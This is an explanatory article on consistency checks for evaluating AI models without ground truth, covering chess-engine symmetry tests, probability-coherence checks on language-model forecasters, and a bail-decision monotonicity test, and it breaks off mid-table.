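# Consistency checks for evaluating AI models whose answers cannot be verified

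## How to test an answer that nobody can grade

A consistency check tests an AI model when nobody knows the right answers. The evaluator asks the model several related questions and checks whether the answers can all be true together. If they cannot, the model has made a mistake somewhere. Researchers have applied the method to chess engines, language models that forecast world events, and models that make legal judgments.

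Most AI evaluations compare the model's answer with a known one, run it through a program that can verify it, or ask a person to judge it. In formal mathematics, evaluators can rely on a program even when the model's work is too advanced for human readers to judge. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

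For many tasks, nobody can check a model's answer when it is given. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero rates each position between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Its games show that it plays better than any human, but no human can tell whether a position it rates 0.3 should be rated 0.1. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) ask how a tester can claim that an evaluation is wrong if the engine plays better than any tester. A forecast of the make-up of the US Senate in 2035 cannot be checked until 2035. Bail decisions are even harder to check. If the court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended, and people would disagree about the fair decision even if they knew.

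Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied one method to these three cases in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They were mainly concerned with superhuman models, which perform a task better than any human, so no human can grade their individual decisions. Few such models existed outside games in 2023, so they added forecasting and law, where the models were probably no better than people but the answers were just as hard to grade.

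### The form of a check

Call the correct answer to a question its ground truth, whether or not anyone knows it. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions, y₁, …, yₙ their ground truths, and f the model. A check needs two relations that a person can verify: P, between the questions, and Q, between the answers. Whenever P holds between the questions, Q must hold between the true answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

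The evaluator picks questions for which P holds, collects the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), and tests whether Q holds for them, without using the true answers. If Q does not hold, the answers violate the consistency check.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with the 2026 football World Cup, which was then three years away. Let x₁ be "Argentina wins the cup" and x₂ be "Argentina survives the group stage". Argentina cannot win the cup without surviving the group stage (P), so the probability of x₁ can be no larger than the probability of x₂ (Q). A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage violates Q.

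Argentina must either win, survive the group stage and lose later, or go out in the group stage. Let the probabilities of these outcomes be a, b and c, which sum to 1. The chance of winning is a, and the chance of surviving the group stage is a + b, which cannot be smaller than a. No choice of a, b and c gives a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. Probabilities are called coherent if they fit at least one distribution over the possible outcomes, and the model's answers are not coherent.

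Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a tournament but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Argentina can't win the title without getting through the group stage, so at least one answer is wrong, but a consistency check can't show which. If the true chances were 30% for the title and 40% for the group stage, the model overrated Argentina's chance of the title. If they were 50% and 80%, it underrated Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage. If they were 10% and 90%, both answers were wrong.

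It isn't obvious what it means to call a probability "wrong", since Argentina either survives or does not, and the simplest ground truth is 1 or 0. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore require a rule to hold both for every possible set of outcomes and for the forecasts of an ideal forecaster, whose probabilities reflect exactly the uncertainty in the world. The World Cup rule meets both conditions.

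A single violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but a model can pass any number of checks and still be wrong. For example, answers of 50% and 90% satisfy the rule, and so do answers of 5% and 10%, though at most one of these pairs can be right. For most rules, it is computationally infeasible even to prove that a model will never break that one rule.

### Kinds of rule

The consistency rules in use range from requiring answers to be the same to requiring them to obey the laws of probability. Pr(A) is the model's probability that A happens, and Pr(B | A) is its probability that B happens given that A happens.

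| Kind of rule | What must hold between the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Questions with the same meaning get the same answer | A chess position, and the same position with the two sides' pieces exchanged |
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | "Over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035", and "half or less will be" |
| Monotonicity | The answer may move in one direction only | The men's 100 m world record cannot get slower from 2028 to 2032 |
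| Consequence | If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) | Winning the World Cup, and surviving the group stage |
| Conditional probability | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | A party wins the presidency, and wins the popular vote |
| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | The same two events, with each in turn taken as given |

Monotonicity stretches beyond numbers. A longer criminal record should not turn a refusal of bail into a grant, whatever one thinks of the refusal.

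The choice of rule matters because a model can satisfy the easy ones and fail the rest. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on questions and rewritten versions of each. Some rewrites only put a sentence into the passive voice, while others added a double negation or used the contrapositive, which turns "if A then B" into "if not B then not A". GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across all versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. It scored 26.3 percentage points lower on the hardest logical rewrite than on the passive voice, so an evaluator who only rephrased the questions would have seen little of its inconsistency. The gap was 1.7 points for o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length.

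### Hard and soft checks

A hard check uses a rule that always holds, such as a law of probability or the symmetry between the two sides in chess, which follows from the rules of the game. A soft check uses a rule that usually holds or rests on common sense.

Two terms from software testing describe what is at stake. A testing method is sound if every fault it reports is real, and complete if it reports every fault. Fluri and colleagues mainly use hard checks, and say that they do so for the sake of soundness: each violation should be a real bug, even if many bugs go unreported. (Readers who go on to the software literature will find the words the other way round. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define them by what a test accepts, so that a sound test is one that passes only correct behaviour.)

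*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) measured how much soundness a soft check loses. The researchers collected 191 rules from the literature on language software, such as "replacing a word with a synonym should not change the answer", and ran 36 of them on three language models, including GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the rule in 18% of tests. The researchers then read 967 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults, whereas a violation of a rule such as x² = (−x)² is always a real fault. The most common false alarm came from a rewrite that had changed the question too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a typing error had turned "capital" into "apitpul".

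Cho and colleagues used test questions with known answers, so they could also count the wrong answers that the checks missed. In roughly 27% of all tests, the model's answer to the original question was wrong but the check passed; in another 10%, the answer was wrong and the check failed. The checks were not sound, and they were far from complete, since they missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers.

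The line between hard and soft checks is less clear in practice than in theory. Two questions with the same meaning should have the same answer, but people can disagree about whether two questions mean the same thing. One pair from Fluri and colleagues asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% "by 2035" and "before 2035", and a strict reader could take "by 2035" to include 2035 itself. They checked their paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that some may still describe different events. Numerical answers are also seldom equal to the last decimal, so somebody has to decide how large a gap counts as inconsistent. Some differences may even be legitimate. A chess engine's evaluation should hardly change after it plays its own best move, but each move removes a little uncertainty about the result, so Fluri and colleagues ignore small shifts.

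### Asking the same question twice

Because language models pick their words partly at random, the same question can get different answers. A common way to gauge a model's reliability, called sampling agreement, is to ask one question many times and measure how often the answers match. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) distinguish sampling agreement from tests that vary the question. They also object that the field has no agreed definition of consistency, so studies that use the word often measure different things.

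Sampling agreement fits the formula above, with P as "the questions are identical" and Q as "the answers are identical", but it is a very weak rule because a model with no randomness satisfies it whatever it answers. If asked each question fifteen times, the imaginary forecaster in the World Cup example might always give Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Its sampling agreement would be complete even though the two forecasts contradict each other.

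*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the worst case, which it calls a self-consistent error. This is a wrong answer that the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and gives again, with the same meaning, in all of 15 random samples. Repeating the question cannot expose such an error, but asking a related question might.

The two kinds of test also give different results in practice. When Fluri and colleagues asked their forecasting models exactly the same question four times, randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations they had found with paraphrases.

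### Origins in software testing

Programmers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, a term that Barr and colleagues trace to William Howden in 1978. Often no oracle is available, and testers call this the oracle problem.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method of that name, which checks relations between a program's outputs when the right output is unknown. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so the tester can swap the ends, run the program again and compare the results. The tester can also run the program on each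 half of the route and check that the two distances add up to the original.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) points to work before the 1998 report that tested numerical programs against identities. For example, a sine function must give the same value for x and for π − x. The 1998 report extended this approach from identities to relations of any kind, including inequalities. One such inequality is that a search engine should not return more results when the user adds a keyword.

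Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, and Cho and colleagues borrow a definition of metamorphic testing from the software literature that has the same P-implies-Q form. Méndez and colleagues, also in 2023, used the technique under its old name to test the chess engine Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions. Fluri and colleagues' work is new in its setting. A software tester usually lacks the right output because it takes a lot of work to determine, while Fluri and colleagues had in mind answers beyond human knowledge.

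### What a check takes for granted

Inferring an error from a violation requires a few assumptions, the most basic of which is that a true answer exists. Fluri and colleagues include this assumption in their definition, which says that the ground truth exists but is unknown. The assumption is safe for chess positions but doubtful for bail decisions. Even for software, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the assumption of a single ground truth unreasonable, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. A check can still work despite some of this disagreement. For example, a check on bail decisions can work without a single right decision, as long as every defensible standard for bail follows the rule that a worse criminal record never helps the defendant.

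People must also be able to verify P and Q. Verifying Q is usually a matter of arithmetic. P takes more care because it concerns what the questions mean, and a question meant as the negation of another may differ from it in some detail of how the forecast is to be settled. Paleka and colleagues built thousands of question sets and used a language model to remove those that did not fit the intended pattern. This makes large tests practical, but part of the verification then relies on another model. In some domains, a rule that looks sound to a person also turns out to have exceptions.

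Finally, the answers must be estimates of the same quantity. Leela's evaluations are comparable because each stands for the expected result under best play by both sides. Forecasts are comparable only if the model makes them from the same information and making them does not affect the events. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not suit forecasts that influence what they predict. If people act on a warning and avert the harm, forecasts made before and after the warning describe different futures, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

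### Three views of the results

Researchers draw three lessons from consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues (2023) treat a violation as conclusive evidence that the model got something wrong, however strong the model is otherwise. Paleka and colleagues (2024) hold that the amount of inconsistency in a model's forecasts indicates how accurate they will be. The third lesson is that checks reveal little about whether an answer is true. Its main source is *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), which found that most of the wrong answers two leading models gave to finance questions stayed the same when the question changed form. Some authors hold more than one of these views. Paleka and Tramèr co-wrote both the 2023 and 2024 papers, and Zhang and colleagues also write that consistency carries real information about correctness.

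## The view that one contradiction proves an error

Fluri and colleagues accept that people may never be able to confirm that a superhuman model's decision is correct. They pursue the weaker goal of showing that two particular answers cannot both be right, which people can still do.

Fluri and colleagues treat one set of answers that breaks a rule as a counterexample, which is enough to refute the claim that the model always obeys that rule. They conclude that the model "cannot be trusted for absolute correctness".

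The person who finds the contradiction need not be a better judge than the model. Some earlier researchers found mistakes in Go programs by training an opponent to beat them, and others relied on a person or a stronger program to recognise equivalent boards. Fluri and colleagues wanted a method for cases where no stronger program exists. In chess, the rules determine which positions are equivalent, and a beginner can apply them.

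A contradiction proves that at least one of two answers is wrong. This is a small finding, since few people suppose that a model such as a chess engine is right about every position. Fluri and colleagues sometimes claim more, writing that simple logical failures make any forecast from the models they tested "inherently untrustworthy". A single contradiction can't support that, because a model that contradicts itself about Argentina's chances in the World Cup may still forecast next year's inflation well. The wider claim depends on how often contradictions occur and how large they are, which only experiments can show.

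### The chess experiment

Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which estimates how good a position is, with a search through possible moves. Each position that the search evaluates is called a node, so more nodes mean a larger search. Fluri and colleagues had Leela search 400 nodes per evaluation. They also switched off several time-saving features that make its results vary from run to run, so randomness can't account for the contradictions they found.

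They compared Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 to 1, rather than the moves it chose. Two engines that disagree badly about a position can still pick the same move, and a tiny change in evaluation can make an engine switch from one good move to another.

Most of the test positions came from Caissabase, a database of chess games. The researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from games between master-level players. Each position came after move 15 and had at least ten pieces on the board. They avoided openings and endgames because players have studied those heavily. They also generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, in which both sides had the same four pieces and neither could castle.

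They ran four checks. The first uses forced moves. A player in check sometimes has only one legal move, and since the player has no choice, making the move can't change who should win. The evaluation should therefore be the same before and after. (Leela always scores a position for the player whose turn it is, so in practice the second number should be the first with its sign reversed.)

For the second check, the researchers rotated and reflected each pawnless position in seven ways and recorded the largest difference between the evaluations. Pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rooks start, but without them the board has no fixed orientation, so the evaluations should match.

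The third check, mirroring, works for any position. It swaps White's and Black's set-ups and leaves everything else unchanged, so the player to move has exactly the same prospects as before.

For the fourth check, the researchers played the move that Leela recommended and evaluated the new position. If the move is the best one, the evaluation should hardly change.

Unlike the other three rules, this last one isn't exact. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and an evaluation such as 0.3 reflects uncertainty about which it is. The evaluation must reach 1, 0 or −1 by the end of the game, so it has to shift along the way. Fluri and colleagues put the unavoidable shift at about 1/N when N half-moves remain (a half-move is one turn by one player). That is 0.02 with 50 half-moves left and 0.1 with ten. A gap of 0.05 after a recommended move may therefore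 not be an error, but a gap of 0.5 in the middle of a game is far too large to explain in this way.

The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
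| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela was consistent nearly all the time. A gap of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale, the difference between a certain draw and a position as likely to be won as drawn. Recommended moves produced a gap that large in 0.03% of cases, about 120 of 400,000 positions. In three of the four checks, a few gaps were larger than 1, the difference between a certain draw and a certain win.

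The rates don't show which rule is hardest for Leela to follow. The figure for rotated boards is the largest difference in evaluation among eight versions of a position, while the other checks compare two evaluations. The pawnless positions used for rotation were also random arrangements that rarely come up in real games.

One of the worst failures came from a master-level game. With Black to move, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to the square e8. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. If the rook move was the best one available, Black was already losing and the 68% was wrong. If Black did have good winning chances, either a better move existed or the 0% was wrong. The contradiction alone doesn't show which of these is true. In this position, the recommendation was a blunder because the rook move gives White an opportunity to checkmate.

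That example supports the method because it traces a contradiction to a mistake with real consequences. A person can also confirm the mistake by looking at the board. Most of the other contradictions were not confirmed this way, so the only evidence of error in those cases is the contradiction itself.

Fluri and colleagues found all four kinds of contradiction in Stockfish as well. In Leela, they found large contradictions more often when they searched for positions that produced them than when they sampled positions at random.

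### Was Leela superhuman?

The experiment is evidence about superhuman models only if Leela was superhuman at 400 nodes. A chess player who read the researchers' online summary doubted that it was. The commenter agreed that Leela plays at a superhuman level in computer tournaments, but said nobody had shown that it does so with so little search. The commenter thought even 1,600 nodes might be too few, and said that with one node Leela was only about as good as a human expert. The commenter also tried one of the mirrored positions at home, and Leela found the winning rook move on both boards after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. By this account, the researchers had weakened the engine and then presented its mistakes as those of a superhuman player.

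One of the authors replied that the tested versions were superhuman and cited a strength test by an engine enthusiast. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (Meloni, 2021) put Leela at around 3,000 Elo with 100 nodes. The best human players have peaked a little below 2,900 on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The author added that people who work on Leela thought recent versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. The commenter conceded most of the point after a private exchange with an author, saying that Leela was "almost certainly" superhuman with hundreds of nodes and up to 1,600, though probably not with one.

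The 3,000 figure is rough because it doesn't come from games against people. Meloni used Fruit as his reference, an old engine rated 2,830 on a list calibrated with hundreds of games between computers and humans. He slowed Fruit down to match the hardware of that time and worked out the other engines' ratings from games between programs. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) puts a small Leela network with 1,500 nodes at around 3,050 Elo and calls it superhuman, but that estimate relies on Meloni's scale and isn't an independent measurement.

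Better evidence comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), in which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without any search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which they describe as grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, the same network was rated 2,299, while Leela, using 400 rounds of search per move, was rated 2,858. With that 559-point gap, Leela would be expected to take about 96% of the points in a match between the two. The comparison is imperfect because ratings from fast online games are on a different scale from those of slow tournament chess, and the Leela network was not the one that Fluri and colleagues used. But a program that can beat a grandmaster-level player by such a wide margin is very likely better than any human.

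The exception for one node also looks right. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a Lichess bot that plays Leela's moves without search has achieved ratings above 2,600, far better than most amateurs but clearly below the best humans. Fluri and colleagues included a one-node setting when they varied the amount of search, and the many contradictions they found there provide little evidence about superhuman models.

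The objection is still partly right. Leela may well stop contradicting itself about a given position if it can search for longer, and the researchers found fewer failures as they added nodes. But their claim requires only that a player better than any human made the errors, even if a longer search would remove them. Leela was almost certainly that strong at 400 nodes.

### The forecasting tests of 2023

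The second experiment used two language models from March 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 forecasting questions and turned them into 1,220 variants. They showed each model one worked example and told it to reason before giving a number. They asked each question three times at the setting with the least randomness and used the median as the model's answer.

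For each of four rules, they defined a score that measures the size of a violation, from 0 (none) to 1. They called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

| Rule | Sets of questions | Size of the violation | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | Distance of Pr(A) + Pr(not A) from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | Highest minus lowest probability among four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
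| Monotonicity | 50 | (1 − ρ) / 2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | Square root of the distance between Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) and Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the monotonicity score, ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the years they refer to (2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040). It is 1 if the five forecasts are in the right order and −1 if they are in reverse order. Small ordering errors produce low violation scores. If a model swaps the forecasts for two neighbouring years, so that it expects the 100 m record to get slower from 2028 to 2032, but has everything else in order, the violation scores only 0.05. GPT-4 scored above 0.2 on eight of the 50 questions, which requires forecasts that are badly out of order.

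The score for Bayes' rule is much stricter because it uses a square root. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and, if it does, an 80% chance of also winning the popular vote. These answers imply a 40% chance of winning both. Suppose the model also gives it a 50% chance of winning the popular vote and, if it does, a 90% chance of winning the presidency. These answers imply a 45% chance of winning both. The score is the square root of the 0.05 gap, about 0.22, which counts as a strong violation. If the probabilities of two opposite events added up to 105%, the same gap would score 0.05.

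GPT-4's 58.8% on Bayes' rule and 10.9% on negation are therefore not on the same scale, and the contrast between them overstates how much worse it was at the harder rule. Its average score on Bayes' rule was 0.25, which corresponds to a gap of about six points between the two products. Its average gap on negation was ten points. (A six-point gap is still serious when the products themselves are small.)

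Comparing the two models on the same rule avoids this problem. GPT-4 made far fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5-turbo on the first three rules, but on Bayes' rule it made them in 30 of 51 sets of questions, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers repeated the test with more randomness, GPT-4 did worse than the older model, with violations in 38 sets compared with 33. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complicated checks could keep exposing failures even if models improve drastically. Two models and 51 sets of questions are weak evidence for that, but they do show that GPT-4's improvement on the simple rules did not extend to Bayes' rule.

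GPT-3.5-turbo's worst scores on negation often occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or interpreted the question correctly but gave the probability of the opposite event. GPT-4 didn't have this problem. Such a contradiction still proves that an answer was wrong, but the error is in how the model read or answered the question, and its underlying forecasts may have been coherent.

Randomness explains only a little of the inconsistency. When GPT-3.5-turbo got the same wording four times, about 6% of the questions produced a strong violation, compared with 31% when the wording changed. The models also often rounded their answers to multiples of 5%, which can add up to 0.05 to a score for negation or paraphrase. For Bayes' rule, the square root magnifies the effect, and rounding alone can push a score past 0.2. But Fluri and colleagues judged even GPT-4's violations too large for rounding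 to be a significant factor. Because GPT-4 had helped to write many of the questions, they think their rates, if anything, understate its inconsistency.

These figures are out of date. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues could assume that language models forecast worse than people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entries were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

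The kind of contradiction recorded in 2023 didn't end with GPT-4, although the 2023 rates can't be used as estimates for current models. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews studies since 2023 that found incoherent probabilities in several families of language models, including some that reason at length before they answer. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI forecasters "now understand probabilities add to 100%", but he offers no measurement to support this impression.

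### The bail test

In their third experiment, Fluri and colleagues tested models on legal decisions. In one test, they reworded the facts of human-rights cases to see whether the verdict changed. In the other, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail.

The suspects came from data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. For each of 1,560 suspects, the model received their age, sex, charge, and number of earlier crimes and juvenile charges. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each suspect, five with a worse record and five with a better one, by changing one or two details about the charge or the earlier offences while keeping age and sex the same.

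Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. The researchers asked about bail instead, because predicting a lower chance of reoffending for a worse record might not be a mistake. They thought it conceivable, if unlikely, that beyond some point an additional crime lowers the true chance of reoffending. Granting bail because the record is worse, however, is unfair on any view.

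They counted 78 suspects, or 5%, for whom at least one altered record moved the decision in the wrong direction. They describe these as denials of bail that changed when the record got worse, but most were not outright reversals. The model could also answer that it was undecided, and a move from "no" to "undecided" counted as a violation. A worse record turned a refusal into a grant of bail in only three cases. In seven more, the model granted bail to the original suspect but refused it when the same suspect had a better record. When the model's answers were more random, the total fell to 21, with one full reversal in each direction.

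A move to "undecided" is weaker evidence of error than a reversal. It violates the rule only if "undecided" counts as partial approval, between "no" and "yes", but a model that answers "undecided" may just be leaving a difficult case to the judge. The ten reversals violate the rule without this assumption. They amount to 0.6% of the suspects, and the model had ten chances to violate the rule for each suspect.

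Fluri and colleagues answer that it is unacceptable in a real court for even one defendant to be better off for having committed more crimes. Their view is strongest here, because each defendant is entitled to a fair decision, however good the model's record with other defendants. A chess engine, by contrast, is still worth consulting if it misjudges one position in ten thousand, because a player cares about winning overall.

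The low rate isn't very reassuring in any case. The researchers attribute it to the model having only a handful of facts about each person, which let it apply a simple rule almost every time. The test doesn't show that the rule was a good one.

### What a pass is worth

Fluri and colleagues draw no conclusions about models that pass the checks. They warn against treating a pass as a guarantee of safety, since a thoroughly consistent model could still be dangerous in other ways.

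A useless model can pass these consistency checks. An engine that rated every position as a draw would get a perfect score on all four chess checks. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would pass the checks for negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule, and a judge who refused bail to everyone would never favour a defendant with a worse record. Asking more questions under the same rules would not expose any of them.

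Writing better rules helps only up to a point. Andrews describes exhaustive tests, which a set of stated probabilities passes if and only if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Answers that pass cannot fail any other test of coherence, but the distribution that fits them may describe the world very badly. A model can even choose between gambles exactly as a rational agent with definite beliefs and goals would, and Andrews points out that both the beliefs and the goals "could be terrible".

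## The view that the amount of contradiction measures a model

Fluri and colleagues needed only one contradiction to show that a model makes mistakes. Paleka and colleagues find a yes-or-no verdict too strict to be useful, because every real forecaster contradicts itself a little. An election model might give a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next. This breaks the rule that the same question gets the same answer, but nobody would discard the model for it. Paleka and colleagues therefore ask how much a forecaster contradicts itself, and expect the amount to indicate how good its forecasts are. Among the models they tested, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. This approach requires a measure that gives little weight to noise and is comparable across rules.

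### Why separate scores do not add up

Fluri and colleagues scored each rule with its own formula, so an average of their scores depends heavily on which formulas they chose.

Most of those formulas also treat a gap of ten percentage points as equally bad wherever it occurs. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, while another gives 89% and 1%. Both totals miss 100% by ten points. But the first forecaster has in effect put the event at both 50% and 40%, and the second has put it at both 89% and 99%. The second forecaster's answers imply that the chance of the event not happening is either 11% or 1%, an elevenfold difference that would matter to anyone insuring against that outcome.

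Counting violations instead of measuring their size doesn't solve the problem, because chance alone satisfies some rules more often than others, as Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. Take two statements that are each true or false at random. The rule "if the first is true, so is the second" holds in three of the four possible combinations, while "exactly one of them is true" holds in only two. A score of 75% is therefore no better than chance on the first rule, but halfway between chance and a perfect score on the second. Richardson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the chance rate from the score, then dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the chance rate. They also measure how much information each rule provides, which is 0.415 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second.

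### Profit as a common unit

For every rule, Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. This comes from the Dutch book, a set of bets at someone's stated odds that makes them lose whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets. One costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the event happens, and the other costs $0.60 and pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10 and has to pay out exactly $1.

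If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this deal forever, so even a tiny contradiction would yield unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues avoid this with a logarithmic market maker, which comes from Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets and changes its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns log(p/q) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The trader therefore makes money by moving a price towards the truth and loses money by moving it away. The guaranteed profit runs out once the prices no longer contradict each other.

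The forecaster's answers q₁, …, qₙ are the opening prices, and the trader chooses new prices p₁, …, pₙ. Let ω be one way in which all the questions could turn out together, and gᵢ(p, ω) the trader's gain or loss on question i in that case. The size of the violation is

V = max over p of [ min over ω of Σᵢ gᵢ(p, ω) ]

The trader chooses the prices that give the best worst-case result. Only logically possible outcomes count, so an event and its opposite never both happen. If the condition of a conditional question isn't met, the gain on that question is zero.

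For negation, the trader moves the event's price to some p and the price of its opposite to 1 − p. The best p gives the same profit whether or not the event happens, and solving for it yields

V = −2 log( √(Pr(A) × (1 − Pr(not A))) + √((1 − Pr(A)) × Pr(not A)) )

With answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the two products are 0.20 and 0.30. Their square roots add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader earns this by moving the price of the event to 0.45 and the price of its opposite to 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about one cent in both cases.

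With answers of 0.6 and 0.6, V is about 0.041. The total is twice as far from 1 as with 0.5 and 0.6, and the profit is four times as large. With 0.5 and 0.51, V is only about 0.0001, so the usual variation between runs adds little to it. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 miss 1 by 0.10, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but V is about 0.057, more than five times as large, because the logarithm gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1.

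Other rules use the same unit. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency, an 80% chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, and a 50% chance of winning both. The formula for conditional probability again gives a profit of about 0.010. The first two forecasts imply a 40% chance of winning both, so here too the forecaster has in effect given the same event both 40% and 50%.

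Even with a common unit, sets of different sizes can be compared by profit per set or by profit per question. Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions about events up to 2028. A rule that links four questions through a chain of conditional probabilities produced an average profit of 0.044 per set, compared with 0.033 for negation, which links two. Dividing by the number of questions reverses the order, giving 0.011 for the chain and 0.016 for negation. They report both versions, and neither is obviously the right one for deciding which rule is harder for a model to follow.

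### A statistical version

Their second measure, the frequentist metric, compares the forecaster with an imaginary one that is sensible but noisy. The imaginary forecaster simulates the world n times and reports the share of runs in which each event happened. Its answers to related questions will rarely fit together perfectly, because each estimate has some sampling error. The metric expresses the real forecaster's inconsistency in units of this expected error. For negation, the score is

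v = |Pr(A) + Pr(not A) − 1| / √( Pr(A)(1 − Pr(A)) + Pr(not A)(1 − Pr(not A)) )

with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The denominator shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, where a simulation would produce less noise, so a given gap counts for more there.

| Pr(A) and Pr(not A) | Distance of the total from 1 | Arbitrage profit | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
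| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

With either measure, evaluators can count violations as well as average them, but counting requires a threshold. Paleka and colleagues count an arbitrage profit of at least 0.01 as a violation, which is roughly the profit available when a forecaster's probabilities for two opposite outcomes add up to 110%. For the frequentist metric, they assume 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level, which puts the threshold at 0.129. Answers of 0.50 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass. They chose 400 to make the two thresholds about equally strict, not as an estimate of how noisy any real model is.

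### The ten checks and their questions

They applied these measures to ten rules.

| Check | Questions | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, where A implies B | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) |
| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) |
| And | A; B; A and B | Pr(A and B) is no more than the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and no less than Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 |
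| Or | A; B; A or B | Pr(A or B) is no less than the larger of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and no more than their sum |
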